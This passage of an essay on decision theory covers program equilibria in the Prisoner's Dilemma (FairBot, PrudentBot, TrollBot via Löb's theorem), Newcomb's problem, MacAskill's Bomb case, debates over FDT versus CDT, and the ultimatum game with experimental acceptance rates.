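$$\text{if PA proves } (\Box P \to P), \text{ then PA proves } P.$$

Löb's theorem implies that PA can prove "if PA proves P, then P" for a particular statement P only if it can prove P itself. This may seem backwards, because one would expect PA to be able to prove that whatever it proves is true.

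Take two FairBots, which may differ in their code. Let $A$ be the statement that the first cooperates with the second, and $B$ the statement that the second cooperates with the first. The argument has five steps. PA can carry out all but the last, which applies Löb's theorem to PA.

1. From the code of the two programs, $\Box B \to A$ and $\Box A \to B$. Each program cooperates if there is a proof that the other does.
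2. Putting these together, $(\Box A \land \Box B) \to (A \land B)$.
3. A proof of "$A$ and $B$" contains a proof of each, so $\Box(A \land B) \to (\Box A \land \Box B)$.
4. From steps 2 and 3, $\Box(A \land B) \to (A \land B)$.
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves $A \land B$.

Both searches therefore succeed, and the two programs cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev was the first to prove this, in an unpublished draft. The argument doesn't require the texts to match, so FairBot also cooperates with FairBots in other programming languages, and even with some that use different axioms. A pair of FairBots is also a program equilibrium, because a programmer who switches to a program that defects against FairBot makes FairBot defect as well, and earns 1 instead of 3. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) restates this result.

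The outcome depends on which move needs a proof. A program could reverse FairBot's rule and cooperate unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Two such programs defect against each other, even though their rule sounds more generous than FairBot's. The argument is the same as for two FairBots, with "defect" in place of "cooperate", so by Löb's theorem each program finds a proof that the other defects.

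*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) solves the open problem of what happens when FairBot meets its mirror image, for versions that search only proofs up to a fixed length. It uses a proof system in which swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns any proof into another proof of the same length. The swap also turns one program into the other, so the two must make opposite moves. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects. It earns 5, and its mirror image earns 0. The mirror image, which cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent defects, thus does worse than a rock that always defects, which would have earned 1 in its place.

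The limit on proof length matters because no real program can search every possible proof. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* gives a version of the theorem for limited searches, and two limited FairBots still cooperate if the limit is high enough. But the searches would be far too long to run in practice. Duclaux and colleagues proved what the programs would do instead of running them.

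### PrudentBot

FairBot does worse than a "defect" rock when its opponent is a "cooperate" rock. FairBot can easily prove that this opponent will cooperate, so it cooperates too and earns 3, whereas the "defect" rock would have earned 5.

Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to fix this. It requires two proofs before it cooperates. The first, as with FairBot, is a proof in PA that the opponent will cooperate with it. The second is a proof that the opponent would defect against a "defect" rock. A "cooperate" rock fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it and earns 5.

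PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot only if FairBot passes the second test. FairBot defects against a "defect" rock, because there is no proof that the rock will cooperate. But PA can't prove that FairBot defects, because if PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including that the rock cooperates, and PA can't prove its own consistency. PrudentBot therefore runs its second search in PA+1, which is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent, and there FairBot's defection can be proved. That leaves the first test. PrudentBot and FairBot each cooperate if there is a proof that the other does, so they cooperate with each other by Löb's theorem, as before. The same reasoning works for two PrudentBots.

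The payoffs to each program are as follows.

| In the seat | Against a "defect" rock | Against a "cooperate" rock | Against FairBot | Against its own copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Defect" rock | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| "Cooperate" rock | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| CliqueBot | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| FairBot | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| PrudentBot | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

Within each of the first three columns, every program faces the same counterpart, so reading down the column gives the same-seat comparison. CliqueBot scores 2 points less than the best rock against FairBot, and FairBot scores 2 points less than the best rock against the "cooperate" rock. PrudentBot matches the best rock in all three columns. In the last column, the counterpart differs in every row, but against a PrudentBot the "defect" rock would get 1 and the "cooperate" rock 0, both less than PrudentBot gets.

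PrudentBot has to check how its opponent treats a third party in order to tell FairBot apart from a "cooperate" rock. Barasz and colleagues study *modal agents*, programs whose moves depend only on which statements they can prove about the opponent's moves against them and against simpler modal agents. They show that a modal agent that checks only whether its opponent will cooperate with it cannot cooperate with FairBot and also defect against the rock. If it cooperates with FairBot, then FairBot provably cooperates back, and so does the rock. The check gives the same result for both, so the agent has to treat them alike.

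### Whether to exploit a "cooperate" rock

Barasz and colleagues use a deliberately silly example to answer the objection that FairBot is right and PrudentBot is taking advantage of a harmless opponent. You have a cold and are deciding whether to go out, at the risk of infecting your friends. The cold virus could mutate and put you in hospital, but you know that it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus is a "cooperate" rock. "Cooperating" with it would mean infecting your friends to repay it for not making you sicker, which nobody thinks they owe it.

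Nate Soares makes the same point about LDT. He argues that people mistake LDT agents for friendly ones because LDT agents cooperate in cases where CDT agents don't. An LDT agent cooperates to get more of what it wants, and a rock marked "cooperate" cooperates whatever the agent does, so the agent defects. If the agent cared about the rock's welfare, the payoffs would be different and the game might not be a Prisoner's Dilemma.

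Soares adds a qualification. Suppose that only 10% of the agent's opponents are "cooperate" rocks, and the other 90% cooperate only with agents that cooperate with them *and* would cooperate with such a rock. He says that an LDT agent would then cooperate with the rocks too. With the payoffs used here, being kind to rocks earns 3 every time. Exploiting them earns 5 from each rock but only 1 from everyone else, for an average of

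$$0.1(5) + 0.9(1) = 1.4.$$

If rocks make up a share $s$ of the opponents, exploiting them is worthwhile only if $1 + 4s > 3$, which means that more than half of the opponents must be rocks. An agent in this population that doesn't exploit rocks does worse against them than a "defect" rock would, but it does better on average. Soares doubts that many such onlookers exist.

None of this cooperation requires LDT. As with the matcher, a CDT agent gains by committing itself before the other side reads it, and DiGiovanni points out that it can do this by submitting a conditional program such as CliqueBot. A CDT agent that expects to face PrudentBot should submit PrudentBot, since that earns 3 and a "defect" rock would earn 1.

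### TrollBot and the lack of a best program

PrudentBot matched the best rock against the three counterparts in the table, but not against every program. TrollBot, also from *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, cooperates with an opponent if PA proves that the opponent would cooperate with a "defect" rock, and otherwise defects. A "cooperate" rock meets this condition and earns 3. PrudentBot, FairBot and CliqueBot sensibly defect against a "defect" rock, so TrollBot defects against them and they earn 1.

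No program, however clever, can do at least as well as every rock against both a "defect" rock and TrollBot. If it cooperates with the "defect" rock, it earns 0 in that game, where another "defect" rock would have earned 1. If it defects against the "defect" rock, it earns at most 1 from TrollBot, where a "cooperate" rock would have earned 3. So no program can meet a rock standard that covers both opponents.

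Barasz and colleagues state more generally that, for any two modal agents, either both make the same move against every modal agent or some modal agent cooperates with the first and defects against the second. If their moves differ, the first earns at least 3 against that opponent and the second earns at most 1. The same is true with the two agents swapped, so neither dominates the other. PrudentBot doesn't dominate even a "cooperate" rock, which any defector can exploit.

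For any program $X$, one can write a program that defects against $X$ and cooperates with every other program. $X$ earns at most 1 against it, while any other program that defects against it earns 5.

That last opponent singles out $X$ by its text, so Yudkowsky might reasonably say that his exception covers it. TrollBot is a harder case for him because it responds only to what a program would do, not to how it decides, which makes it a fair problem in the sense from the first section. TrollBot does give up payoff to follow its rule, since it gets 3 from a "cooperate" rock when it could have had 5. But to excuse PrudentBot's result, the exception would have to cover anyone who gives up payoff to reward or punish *behaviour* towards third parties, which is much broader than the original wording.

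A more practical defence is that TrollBots are rare. Suppose an agent meets TrollBot with probability $q$ and a "defect" rock otherwise. PrudentBot always earns 1. A program that cooperates with the "defect" rock, so that TrollBot will cooperate with it, and then defects against TrollBot earns $5q$ on average, which is better only if $q$ exceeds one fifth. Barasz and colleagues say that one shouldn't expect a TrollBot to arise naturally, whereas programs like FairBot and plain rocks are likely to turn up. They call PrudentBot "good enough" against such opponents, but they didn't find a formal way to specify which opponents should count.

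Canning (1992), in *Rationality, Computability, and Nash Equilibrium*, showed that a program can play rationally against a known program if the game belongs to a suitable class of solvable games and the opponent's program is also rational. Restricting the opponents to rational programs leaves out rocks, which are the opponents against which PrudentBot and FairBot play differently.

Even if spiteful and eccentric opponents were excluded, modal agents could still do worse than a rock. WaitFairBot is a version of FairBot whose cooperation is harder to prove. It cooperates with a "cooperate" rock, but an opponent can prove that WaitFairBot will cooperate only if the opponent's proof system includes strong enough assumptions about consistency. The required assumptions can be made as strong as one likes. According to Barasz and colleagues, who only sketch the proof, every modal agent that defects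 against a "defect" rock will fail to reach mutual cooperation with a WaitFairBot that requires strong enough assumptions. Both then defect, and the agent earns 1 where a "cooperate" rock would have earned 3. WaitFairBot isn't punishing the agent. The agent defects because it can't prove that WaitFairBot would return its cooperation, whereas the rock cooperates without needing a proof.

### Code that is only partly visible

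These results all assume that each program can read all of the other's code. Duclaux and colleagues also studied programs that get only partial information, in the form of probabilities for the programs they might be facing. Their adapted FairBot cooperates if the possible opponents it can prove will cooperate have a high enough total probability.

This program can now be exploited. Suppose its threshold is 80%, and its information gives a 90% chance that the opponent is a willing cooperator and a 10% chance that it is a "defect" rock. The program will cooperate, and if the opponent is the rock, it will earn 0 where a "defect" rock would have earned 1. Raising the threshold above 90% protects the program from the rock but also makes it defect against the willing cooperators.

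If players can change their programs' moves without changing anything their opponents see, even the cooperative equilibria disappear. Duclaux and colleagues say that a player has *undetectable deviations* if, for any program it might submit and any information that program might receive, another program looks the same to the opponent and makes whichever move the player prefers. They prove that when both players have undetectable deviations, the pure program equilibria (in which each player submits one definite program) have the same outcomes as the pure equilibria of the ordinary game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

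If an opponent checks only how a program behaves on a fixed list of test cases, without reading its code, a programmer can submit a program that cooperates in those tests and defects in the real game. A program that really would cooperate with cooperators then does no better for it, because a defector could have passed the same tests.

With full visibility, they matched eight programs against one another, including the two rocks and a FairBot with limited proof length, using payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and -1 in place of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Mutual defection remained an equilibrium. But when they let the more successful programs become more common over time, every population they sampled ended in full cooperation. Only FairBot survived in some populations, but in most it survived alongside "cooperate" rocks and a tit-for-tat program, since all three earn the same when they meet each other.

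Because FairBot did not exploit "cooperate" rocks, the rocks stayed in the population. They did no harm as long as no defectors arrived, but a "defect" rock could easily exploit a population made up only of "cooperate" rocks. When Duclaux and colleagues reduced how much the programs could learn about each other, the most cooperation that an equilibrium could sustain generally fell, and so did the amount that emerged over time.

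## Newcomb's problem and the exception for punished decision procedures

FairBot and PrudentBot can read each other's code. In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, only one side reads the other, and it has no stake in the result. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes an agent standing in front of two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take both boxes or only box B. Before leaving, a predictor who has been right 99% of the time put the million in box B if she expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

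### A rock that takes one box

A rock that always takes only box B finds the million 99% of the time. A rock that always takes both finds it only when the predictor errs, but it is sure of the $1,000 from box A. In dollars, the two rocks expect

$$0.99 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 990{,}000 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.01 \times 1{,}000{,}000 + 1{,}000 = 11{,}000.$$

A CDT agent reasons that box B is already full or empty, and that taking box A as well adds $1,000 either way. It therefore takes both. The predictor usually expects this, so the agent averages $11,000, which is $979,000 less than the one-box rock. The rock would still come out ahead with any predictor who is right more than 50.05% of the time.

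The CDT agent is correct about the boxes as they stand:

| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes dominates taking one, just as defecting dominates cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The result of the same-seat comparison therefore depends on what counts as the seat. If the seat is a meeting with this predictor, who makes a new prediction about whoever sits in it, the one-box rock wins by $979,000. If the seat is a place in front of boxes she has already filled, the two-box rock wins by $1,000, and the CDT agent does exactly as well as that rock. In the notation used earlier, the dispute is over whether the counterpart *c* is the predictor or the boxes.

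### Riches for the irrational

One-boxers ask two-boxers why they aren't rich if they are so smart. David Lewis (1981), in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, answered for the two-boxers that "the riches were reserved for the irrational". Allan Gibbard and William Harper had already argued in 1978 that a good predictor who richly rewards predicted irrationality will make irrational people rich. Yudkowsky and Soares cite James Joyce's 1999 book on causal decision theory for the same defence. On this view, the CDT agent never had a chance at the million, because one of its boxes was already empty, and it took all the money available.

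If this is right, Yudkowsky's exception might cover Newcomb's problem, since the predictor would be punishing a way of deciding. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor punishes only two-boxing. She pays anyone who predictably takes one box, whether because of a theory or a dislike of transparent boxes. They contrast her with a predictor who rewards only agents whose rule is to pick whichever option comes first in the alphabet. An agent that chooses for any other reason gets no reward, whatever it chooses.

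They also point out that a CDT agent would accept a binding commitment to take one box if someone offered it before the prediction, just as it would bind itself before meeting the matcher. With the numbers above, it should be willing to pay up to $979,000 for the commitment.

The same agent would turn down a similar commitment in the smoking lesion problem. There, an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and also gives nearly all of them lung cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000. Evidential decision theory (EDT), CDT's main academic rival, recommends the act that the agent would most like to learn it had done. It recommends not smoking, because smoking would be a sign of the lesion. But a "smoke" rock and a "don't smoke" rock have the same chance of cancer, so the first is $1,000 better off. The EDT agent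 does worse than a rock here and the CDT agent doesn't, so the rock comparison favors CDT in this problem, though it counts against CDT in problems with predictors.

Lewis wondered whether every theory could excuse its followers' poverty by saying that someone had rewarded irrationality. EDT recommends taking one box if one-boxers' probability of finding the million exceeds two-boxers' by more than 0.001, because the extra $1,000 from taking both boxes is a thousandth of the million. Suppose the predictor announces that she will leave the million only for people she expects to make whichever choice EDT calls irrational.

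- If that choice is taking one box, one-boxers almost certainly get the million, so EDT recommends taking one box.
- If it is taking both, two-boxers almost certainly get the million, so EDT recommends taking both.
- If EDT is indifferent, she never leaves the million, and EDT recommends taking both for the extra $1,000.

All three suppositions contradict themselves, so she can't carry out this policy. She can reward the choice that is irrational according to CDT, but she can't reward the choice that is irrational according to EDT unless she does it by surprise. Lewis, a committed two-boxer, regretfully called the result a standoff. Two-boxers deny that their poverty proves anything and one-boxers disagree, but both positions are consistent.

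Some later defenders of CDT agree that the argument about riches leaves the matter open, a position Bales defends in *Richness and rationality*. In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow (2021) has a two-boxer conclude that the sign of rationality is the wealth one *creates* in the long run, not the wealth one ends up with. By the simplest measure of wealth created, a two-boxer always leaves with $1,000 more than a one-boxer would have taken from the same boxes.

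The excuse works less well in Death in Damascus, another case that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss. Death predicts perfectly where the agent will be tomorrow and waits there. Survival is worth $1,000,000, and fleeing from Damascus to Aleppo costs $1,000. A rock that always stays dies but saves the $1,000. A CDT agent wants to do the opposite of whatever it expects to do. In Joyce's version of CDT, it flees 49.95% of the time, so it loses about $500 more than the rock on average, even though nobody has reserved any riches for the rock. The agent would also refuse to pay $1 for a truly random coin that gave it an even chance of escape, because it acts as if its chances were already that good. A rock that always bought the coin and obeyed it would do about half a million dollars better. According to *On Functional Decision Theory*, though, most defenders of CDT don't accept that their theory goes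 wrong in well-known cases of this kind.

### Which problems are fair

Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem fair if the agent has no false beliefs and its payoff depends "only on the agent's behavior in the dilemma at hand". The last few words exclude opponents such as TrollBot, which respond to what a program would do in a different game. Yudkowsky and Soares say that functional decision theory (FDT), their version of LDT, appears superior to CDT and EDT across fair problems, and that they haven't managed to construct an intuitively fair one where it loses.

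A commenter on *LDT (and everything else) can be irrational* described an unfair game that pays $0 to anyone who implements LDT or has ever implemented it, and $100 to everyone else. An ordinary rock gets $100. An LDT agent gets nothing whatever it does, even if it turns itself into a rock, because it once implemented LDT. In *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, a critic similarly imagines a government that tortures everyone who believes FDT. A reader answered that one can construct such a world for any decision theory, so the example is no evidence against FDT.

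To separate these games from Newcomb's problem, we can change how an agent arrives at its decisions while keeping everything it does and would do the same. In the $100 game, replacing an LDT agent with a rock that makes the same moves changes the payoff from $0 to $100, but in Newcomb's problem, replacing one reliable one-boxer with another doesn't change the payoff. The test is stated without reference to LDT, and a defender of CDT who ran it would get the same results. It amounts to the condition from the first section that the counterpart must treat a copy of a rock as it would have treated the original. A CDT agent therefore can't use the exception to explain away its $11,000, since it would have got $990,000 on average if it had been reliably disposed to one-box, like the other rock.

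But an agent can do worse than a rock even in games that pass the test. Yudkowsky and Soares admit in a footnote that they could take a copy of an FDT agent and punish anyone who makes the same choice as the copy. This game responds only to actions, yet the FDT agent always loses and a rock fixed on the other option always wins. They think the game is intuitively unfair, and that the FDT agent's result should be compared with that of a CDT agent that has to act differently from a copy of itself. They don't know how to construct the equivalent game for a different agent in general, so their definition of fairness is unfinished.

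How the predictor makes her predictions also matters. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2019) points out that if Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, she could predict from nationality alone, without examining anyone's reasoning. If she does, an English agent will find box B empty whatever its policy, so an English one-box rock gets nothing and an English two-box rock gets $1,000. CDT matches the better rock here. MacAskill thinks that FDT would also take both boxes, because the predictor isn't running anything like the agent's algorithm. He counts this against FDT, since the intuition in favour of one-boxing never seemed to depend on such details.

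The rock comparison gives FDT a partial answer, because becoming a one-boxer earns the agent more when the predictor understands the agent, but not when the prediction rests on a mere statistical regularity. But it also means that an agent can't tell which rock to copy from the predictor's 99% record alone. MacAskill adds that there are many intermediate cases between these two, and he finds it implausible that a tiny physical change somewhere along the way should reverse the right choice.

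*On Functional Decision Theory*, by the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, raises a different problem, which is that "depends" in the definition can be read in more than one way. An EDT supporter can say that an outcome depends on an act if the act is evidence for it, and on that reading EDT will often do best in fair problems. A CDT supporter can say that Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the payoff depends on the contents of box B, which the agent doesn't control. Schwarz can vaguely see a reading on which FDT does better in many fair problems, but he calls it "tailored to FDT".

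I don't think this objection affects the contrast with the $100 game. That contrast depends only on how the predictor would have treated agents who behaved the same way for different reasons, which is an ordinary question about cause and effect. But a defender of CDT can accept the contrast and still deny that an agent's success in fair problems measures its rationality. Measuring rationality that way gives the agent credit for what the predictor put in the box, and according to CDT, a choice deserves no credit for that.

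In Schwarz's Procreation case, an FDT agent also does badly, although nobody predicts or punishes anything. The agent knows that having children would make its life miserable, but it prefers a miserable life to never existing. It has reason to think its father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, the agent would probably never have been born, so FDT tells it to have children. A "no children" rock with the same father would have had a better life.

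One reader replied that the case is inconsistent if every ancestor faced the same choice and each was certain to decide as the next one would. Schwarz said he had meant the connection between generations to be only probable. A defender of FDT could instead call the case unfair, because the agent's existence depends on its father's behaviour and not on its own. But FDT treats a predictor's simulation of the agent as another instance of the agent's decision, so the defender would have to explain why the decision of a father who reasons in the same way isn't one too.

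### The Bomb case

MacAskill also devised Bomb, the case from the first section in which the agent can see a live bomb in the Left box. In his version, taking the Right box costs $100. The predictor simulates the agent and errs once in a trillion trillion times. She has left a note saying that she predicted Right and therefore put the bomb in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor, so the agent has no reputation to protect and nobody to set an example for.

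| | On average, before the prediction | Once the bomb is visible |
|---|---|---|
| "Always Left" rock | Burns to death one time in a trillion trillion | Burns to death |
| "Always Right" rock | Pays $100 | Pays $100 |

Suppose a trillion trillion rocks of each kind went through this. The "Left" rocks would lose about one life between them. The "Right" rocks would lose no lives, but each would pay $100, and nearly all would find a bomb in the Left box. Before the prediction, "always Left" is better unless the agent values its life at more than a hundred trillion trillion dollars. After the agent sees the bomb, "always Right" is better if its life is worth more than $100.

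FDT recommends Left even then. MacAskill thinks this violates Guaranteed Payoffs, a principle he thinks any decision theory should satisfy. Under this principle, an agent that knows exactly what each option will bring should take the best one. FDT's defenders can't use the exception, because the predictor isn't punishing FDT for how it decides. They have to argue that the left-hand column of the table is the one that matters.

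Abram Demski, who had commented on a draft of MacAskill's essay, says this openly. He would judge a policy by its expected payoff under the probabilities that held before the agent saw anything. He argues that anyone who poses a decision problem should have a way of reliably putting agents into it, and should judge agents by how well they handle that whole process. MacAskill replied that if an agent expected to prefer an avocado sandwich to a hummus one, but has since tasted both and prefers hummus, it should obviously choose hummus, whatever its earlier probabilities were. Demski answered that the best policy by those earlier probabilities is "choose whichever I turn out to like", which also leads to hummus. Judging by the earlier probabilities usually gives the same advice as using one's latest information, but the two can differ in cases like Bomb, where the agent's response to what it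 sees helps to determine what it sees.

Another commenter on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* noticed that MacAskill's description leaves out what the *simulated* agent sees. This matters if the agent, unlike a rock, can look before it chooses.

| Policy | The simulation sees no bomb | The simulation sees a bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Always Left | Death, one time in a trillion trillion | Death, one time in a trillion trillion |
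| Always Right | $100 | $100 |
| Right only if there is a bomb | $100, one time in a trillion trillion | $100, almost every time |

If the simulation sees no bomb, an agent that takes Right only when it sees a bomb does better than both rocks. The simulation takes Left, so the predictor almost always leaves the bomb out, and when she errs, the real agent sees the bomb and pays to take Right. This version creates no conflict, because an LDT agent also takes Right when it sees a bomb. The conflict arises only if the simulation sees a bomb too, because an agent that would then take Right gives the predictor a reason to put one there.

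In that version, an agent that sees a bomb can't tell whether it is the real agent or the simulation. The commenter thought that a selfish agent should take Right, because its choice matters to it only if it is real. Another reader pointed out that the same agent, before opening its eyes, would have wanted to commit to Left.

Bomb's error rate is so small that it is hard to have reliable intuitions about it. Yudkowsky and Soares have a blackmail case with the same structure and more ordinary numbers. A blackmailer writes a program that will publish a secret unless the victim pays her $1,000. Publication would cost each of them $1,000,000, and she can't stop the program once it is running, so she starts it only if she predicts that the victim will pay. She always blackmails a "pay" rock, which loses $1,000. Suppose she mistakenly blackmails a "refuse" rock 0.09% of the time. That rock loses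 $900 on average.

FDT therefore recommends refusing, even to a victim who already has the letter and will lose $1,000,000 by refusing. As a policy, refusing saves an average of $100 per victim. But if the blackmailer became slightly worse at predicting and made this mistake more than 0.1% of the time, the "pay" rock would do better on average, and FDT would recommend paying. Schwarz thinks that refusing in such cases is insane even when the blackmailer wants only $1, because for someone who already has the letter, "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." But he grants that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

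### Winning as a standard

Yudkowsky and Soares defend FDT mainly by saying that its followers get more of what they want. MacAskill found that they sometimes measure this by what an agent gets over its life, sometimes by the average it would get if it faced one problem repeatedly, and sometimes by what it would get in situations other than its own. He thinks they are mostly asking which decision procedure it would be best for an agent to run, whereas CDT is a theory of which act is right. The two can differ, just as a chess player's goal is checkmate but they play better by following rules such as not bringing the queen out too early.

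MacAskill proposes using CDT to judge both which act is right and what sort of person it is best to be. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting can be the right act even if it is better to be a cooperator, for example because others can tell what sort of person you are. Similarly, in Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is the right act, but before the prediction it is much better to be someone who will take one. If so, a CDT supporter can accept Yudkowsky's conclusion about how to build an agent while rejecting his claim about what a rational agent does. On this view, the $979,000 is a reason to build an agent that takes one box, but not a reason to leave $1,000 behind once the predictor has filled the boxes.

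In *Winning isn't enough*, Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024) argue more generally that telling people to choose whatever wins gives them very little guidance. They consider four things this advice might mean.

An agent could avoid any strategy that is certain to do worse than some alternative, but many decision rules satisfy this. It could keep using whatever does best over many trials, but this requires it to observe the payoffs that matter and survive its mistakes. It could rely on what has worked in the past, but it needs a reason to think the same mechanism is still operating. A predictor who goes by nationality and one who simulates people might have identical records, though only the second would respond to a change in the agent's policy. Finally, it could choose the theory whose advice seems right in examples, but some people will start from Newcomb's problem and others from Bomb.

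A reader who had discussed the post with them argued more sharply that any precise definition of winning already includes a decision theory. In Newcomb's problem, CDT compares the two choices with the contents of the boxes held fixed. EDT compares how people who make each choice can expect to do, and LDT compares policies from before the prediction, so each theory wins by its own measure. *Decision Theory Anti-realism* similarly argues that comparing decision theories always involves asking what would have happened if something had been different, and that the result depends on what one changes.

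The rock standard has this problem too, since it favours LDT in Newcomb's problem only if the rock takes the agent's place before the prediction. Schwarz would rather put agents into a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about, and see which theory gives better results. He says selfish CDT agents generally do better than selfish FDT agents by that measure, but admits he can't prove his measure is the better one.

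Schwarz accepts that an engineer who wants an agent to do well over its whole life should consider which situations its dispositions will get it into. But she can make an agent that refuses blackmail without giving up CDT. She could give it different preferences, such as enough pride that it would rather ruin both itself and the blackmailer than pay. Such an agent refuses because it most wants to refuse, and blackmailers who know this will leave it alone. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but this doesn't worry Schwarz, because he thinks situations like that practically never arise in a world like ours.

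## The ultimatum game against a rock that demands nine dollars

Schwarz's proud agent would rather lose money than give in to a blackmailer. Many people behave a little like this when offered a small share of some money, and economists study the behaviour with the ultimatum game. An experimenter puts up $10, and one player, the proposer, offers some of it to the other, the responder. If the responder accepts, they divide the money that way; otherwise, neither gets anything. They play only once.

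*Ultimatum Game*, a page Yudkowsky edited on the explanatory website Arbital, uses the game as a model of haggling without a market. Suppose the only used car in town is worth $5,000 to its seller and $8,000 to the only buyer. Any price in between leaves both better off, and the sale creates $3,000 of value for them to share. A buyer who refuses to pay more than $5,300 is offering the seller a tenth of that value, which is like offering $1 out of $10.

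A CDT responder accepts $1, because accepting causes it to have a dollar more than refusing would. An EDT responder also accepts, because once it has seen the offer, refusing is no longer evidence of a better one. A proposer who knows it faces either kind of responder therefore offers $1 and keeps $9.

A machine that refuses anything under $9 would do much better as the responder than a CDT agent. A CDT proposer that can read the machine's rule offers $9, since it would rather keep $1 than get nothing. The machine therefore gets $8 more than a CDT responder would. Unlike a rock, it reacts to the size of the offer, but nothing about the proposer can change its threshold. An LDT responder takes into account that the proposer is predicting its reaction to each offer, so it adopts the machine's threshold and also gets $9.

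A CDT responder could also get this result if it could commit itself before the proposer moved. In *Acausal Trade and the Ultimatum Game*, Adam and Becky divide $100. Becky could promise a friend $10,000 if she ever accepts less than $99.99, leaving Adam to choose between a cent and nothing. But Adam could make a similar promise first.

The outcome between two LDT agents is less clear, because each would like to be the one with the fixed demand. According to Arbital, nobody has formally derived a solution in any plausible version of LDT. Yudkowsky has an informal proposal in which the responder accepts low offers only some of the time.

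### What people accept

People also refuse some low offers and take others. The acceptance rates on Arbital match those in *Cognitive reflection predicts the acceptance of unfair ultimatum game offers* (Calvillo and Burgeno, 2015). In that study, 306 students at a Californian university each responded to 20 offers supposedly made by earlier participants, four of each whole-dollar amount from $1 to $5. They accepted 96% of the $5 offers, 79% of the $4 offers, 45% of the $3 offers, 27% of the $2 offers and 20% of the $1 offers.

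These rates give an average of $2.01 per offer. A rock that accepted everything would have averaged $3. The offers were already fixed, so refusing one couldn't improve it. By the same-seat comparison, the students did about a third worse than the rock.

The exact percentages shouldn't be taken too seriously. Calvillo and Burgeno paid only a random subset of the students, and they cite earlier evidence that people refuse hypothetical offers more often than real ones. Over 80% of the students were women and none was older than 43. The set-up also seems to matter a lot. In a separate study, 184 students from the same pool each got a single offer of $2, and 54% accepted, twice the rate for $2 offers in the larger study. Perhaps $2 looks worse next to other people's offers of $4 and $5.

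Calvillo and Burgeno mainly wanted to know whether people refuse unfair offers on impulse. They gave the students puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, such as the price of a ball that costs a dollar less than a bat when the two together cost $1.10. Students who solved more of these accepted more offers, but the scores explained only about 2% of the variation. The better solvers were also more likely to accept *fair* offers, so they may have understood the game better. Other experiments that Calvillo and Burgeno review suggest that refusals are impulsive, since people refuse more unfair offers when they are drunk, short of sleep or under time pressure. But one experiment suggests the opposite, because disrupting a part of the brain thought to restrain selfish impulses made people accept more of them.

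An impulse can still work as a policy if proposers expect it. A proposer who knew the students' acceptance rates would have averaged $4.80 by offering $5 and $1.80 by offering $1. Arbital points out that responders seem to give the proposer about as much, on average, as the proposer tried to give them, at least for offers of $3 or less. It suggests that this habit may have evolved among people who knew fairly well how others would respond.

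*On the Nature of Fair Behavior* (Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, 2003) gives this suggestion some experimental support. It found that responders refuse the same offer at different rates depending on what else the proposer could have offered. For example, responders are much more likely to accept $2 if the rules don't allow the proposer to offer more. A simple dislike of unequal outcomes can't explain this, because the outcome is the same either way. It makes sense if refusals are meant to influence proposers, since a refusal can't lead to a better offer when the proposer isn't allowed to make one.

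But Falk and colleagues explain their results by responders' concern for both the proposer's intentions and the final division of the money, and neither concern requires responders to reason like LDT agents. CORE Econ's *Fair farmers, self-interested students?* reports that responders in Papua New Guinea commonly refused offers of *more* than half, either because they disliked unequal outcomes even in their own favour or because they didn't want to owe the proposer for a large gift. This finding fits the LDT account badly, because refusing a generous offer does nothing to discourage stingy ones.

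### Accepting low offers most of the time

In Yudkowsky's proposal, the responder first decides what amount is fair, which is $5 each if the players are in symmetrical positions. The responder then accepts any offer of $5 or more. They shouldn't accept every lower offer, because a proposer who predicted this would offer $1. But refusing every lower offer is also risky. If the responder thinks $5 is fair and the proposer thinks $4.99 is, both get nothing because they disagree by one cent.

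As in Samin's advice about threats, the solution is to accept low offers just rarely enough that they don't pay. Let $x$ be an offer below $5 and $p(x)$ the probability that the responder accepts it. The proposer keeps $10 - x$ if the responder accepts and nothing otherwise, so offering $x$ is worse for the proposer than offering $5 if

$$p(x)\,(10 - x) < 5, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad p(x) < \frac{5}{10-x}.$$

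To stay slightly below this limit, Arbital suggests

$$p(x) = \left(\frac{5}{10-x}\right)^{1.01}.$$

The exponent slightly lowers the proposer's average payoff for each extra dollar it tries to keep. If the exponent were exactly 1, every offer from $1 to $5 would earn the proposer $5 on average, and it would have no reason to prefer the fair offer.

| Offer | Rule accepts | Proposer averages | Responder averages | Students accepted | Proposer averages with students |
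|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 | 96% | $4.80 |
| $4 | 83% | $4.99 | $3.33 | 79% | $4.74 |
| $3 | 71% | $4.98 | $2.14 | 45% | $3.15 |
| $2 | 62% | $4.98 | $1.24 | 27% | $2.16 |
| $1 | 55% | $4.97 | $0.55 | 20% | $1.80 |

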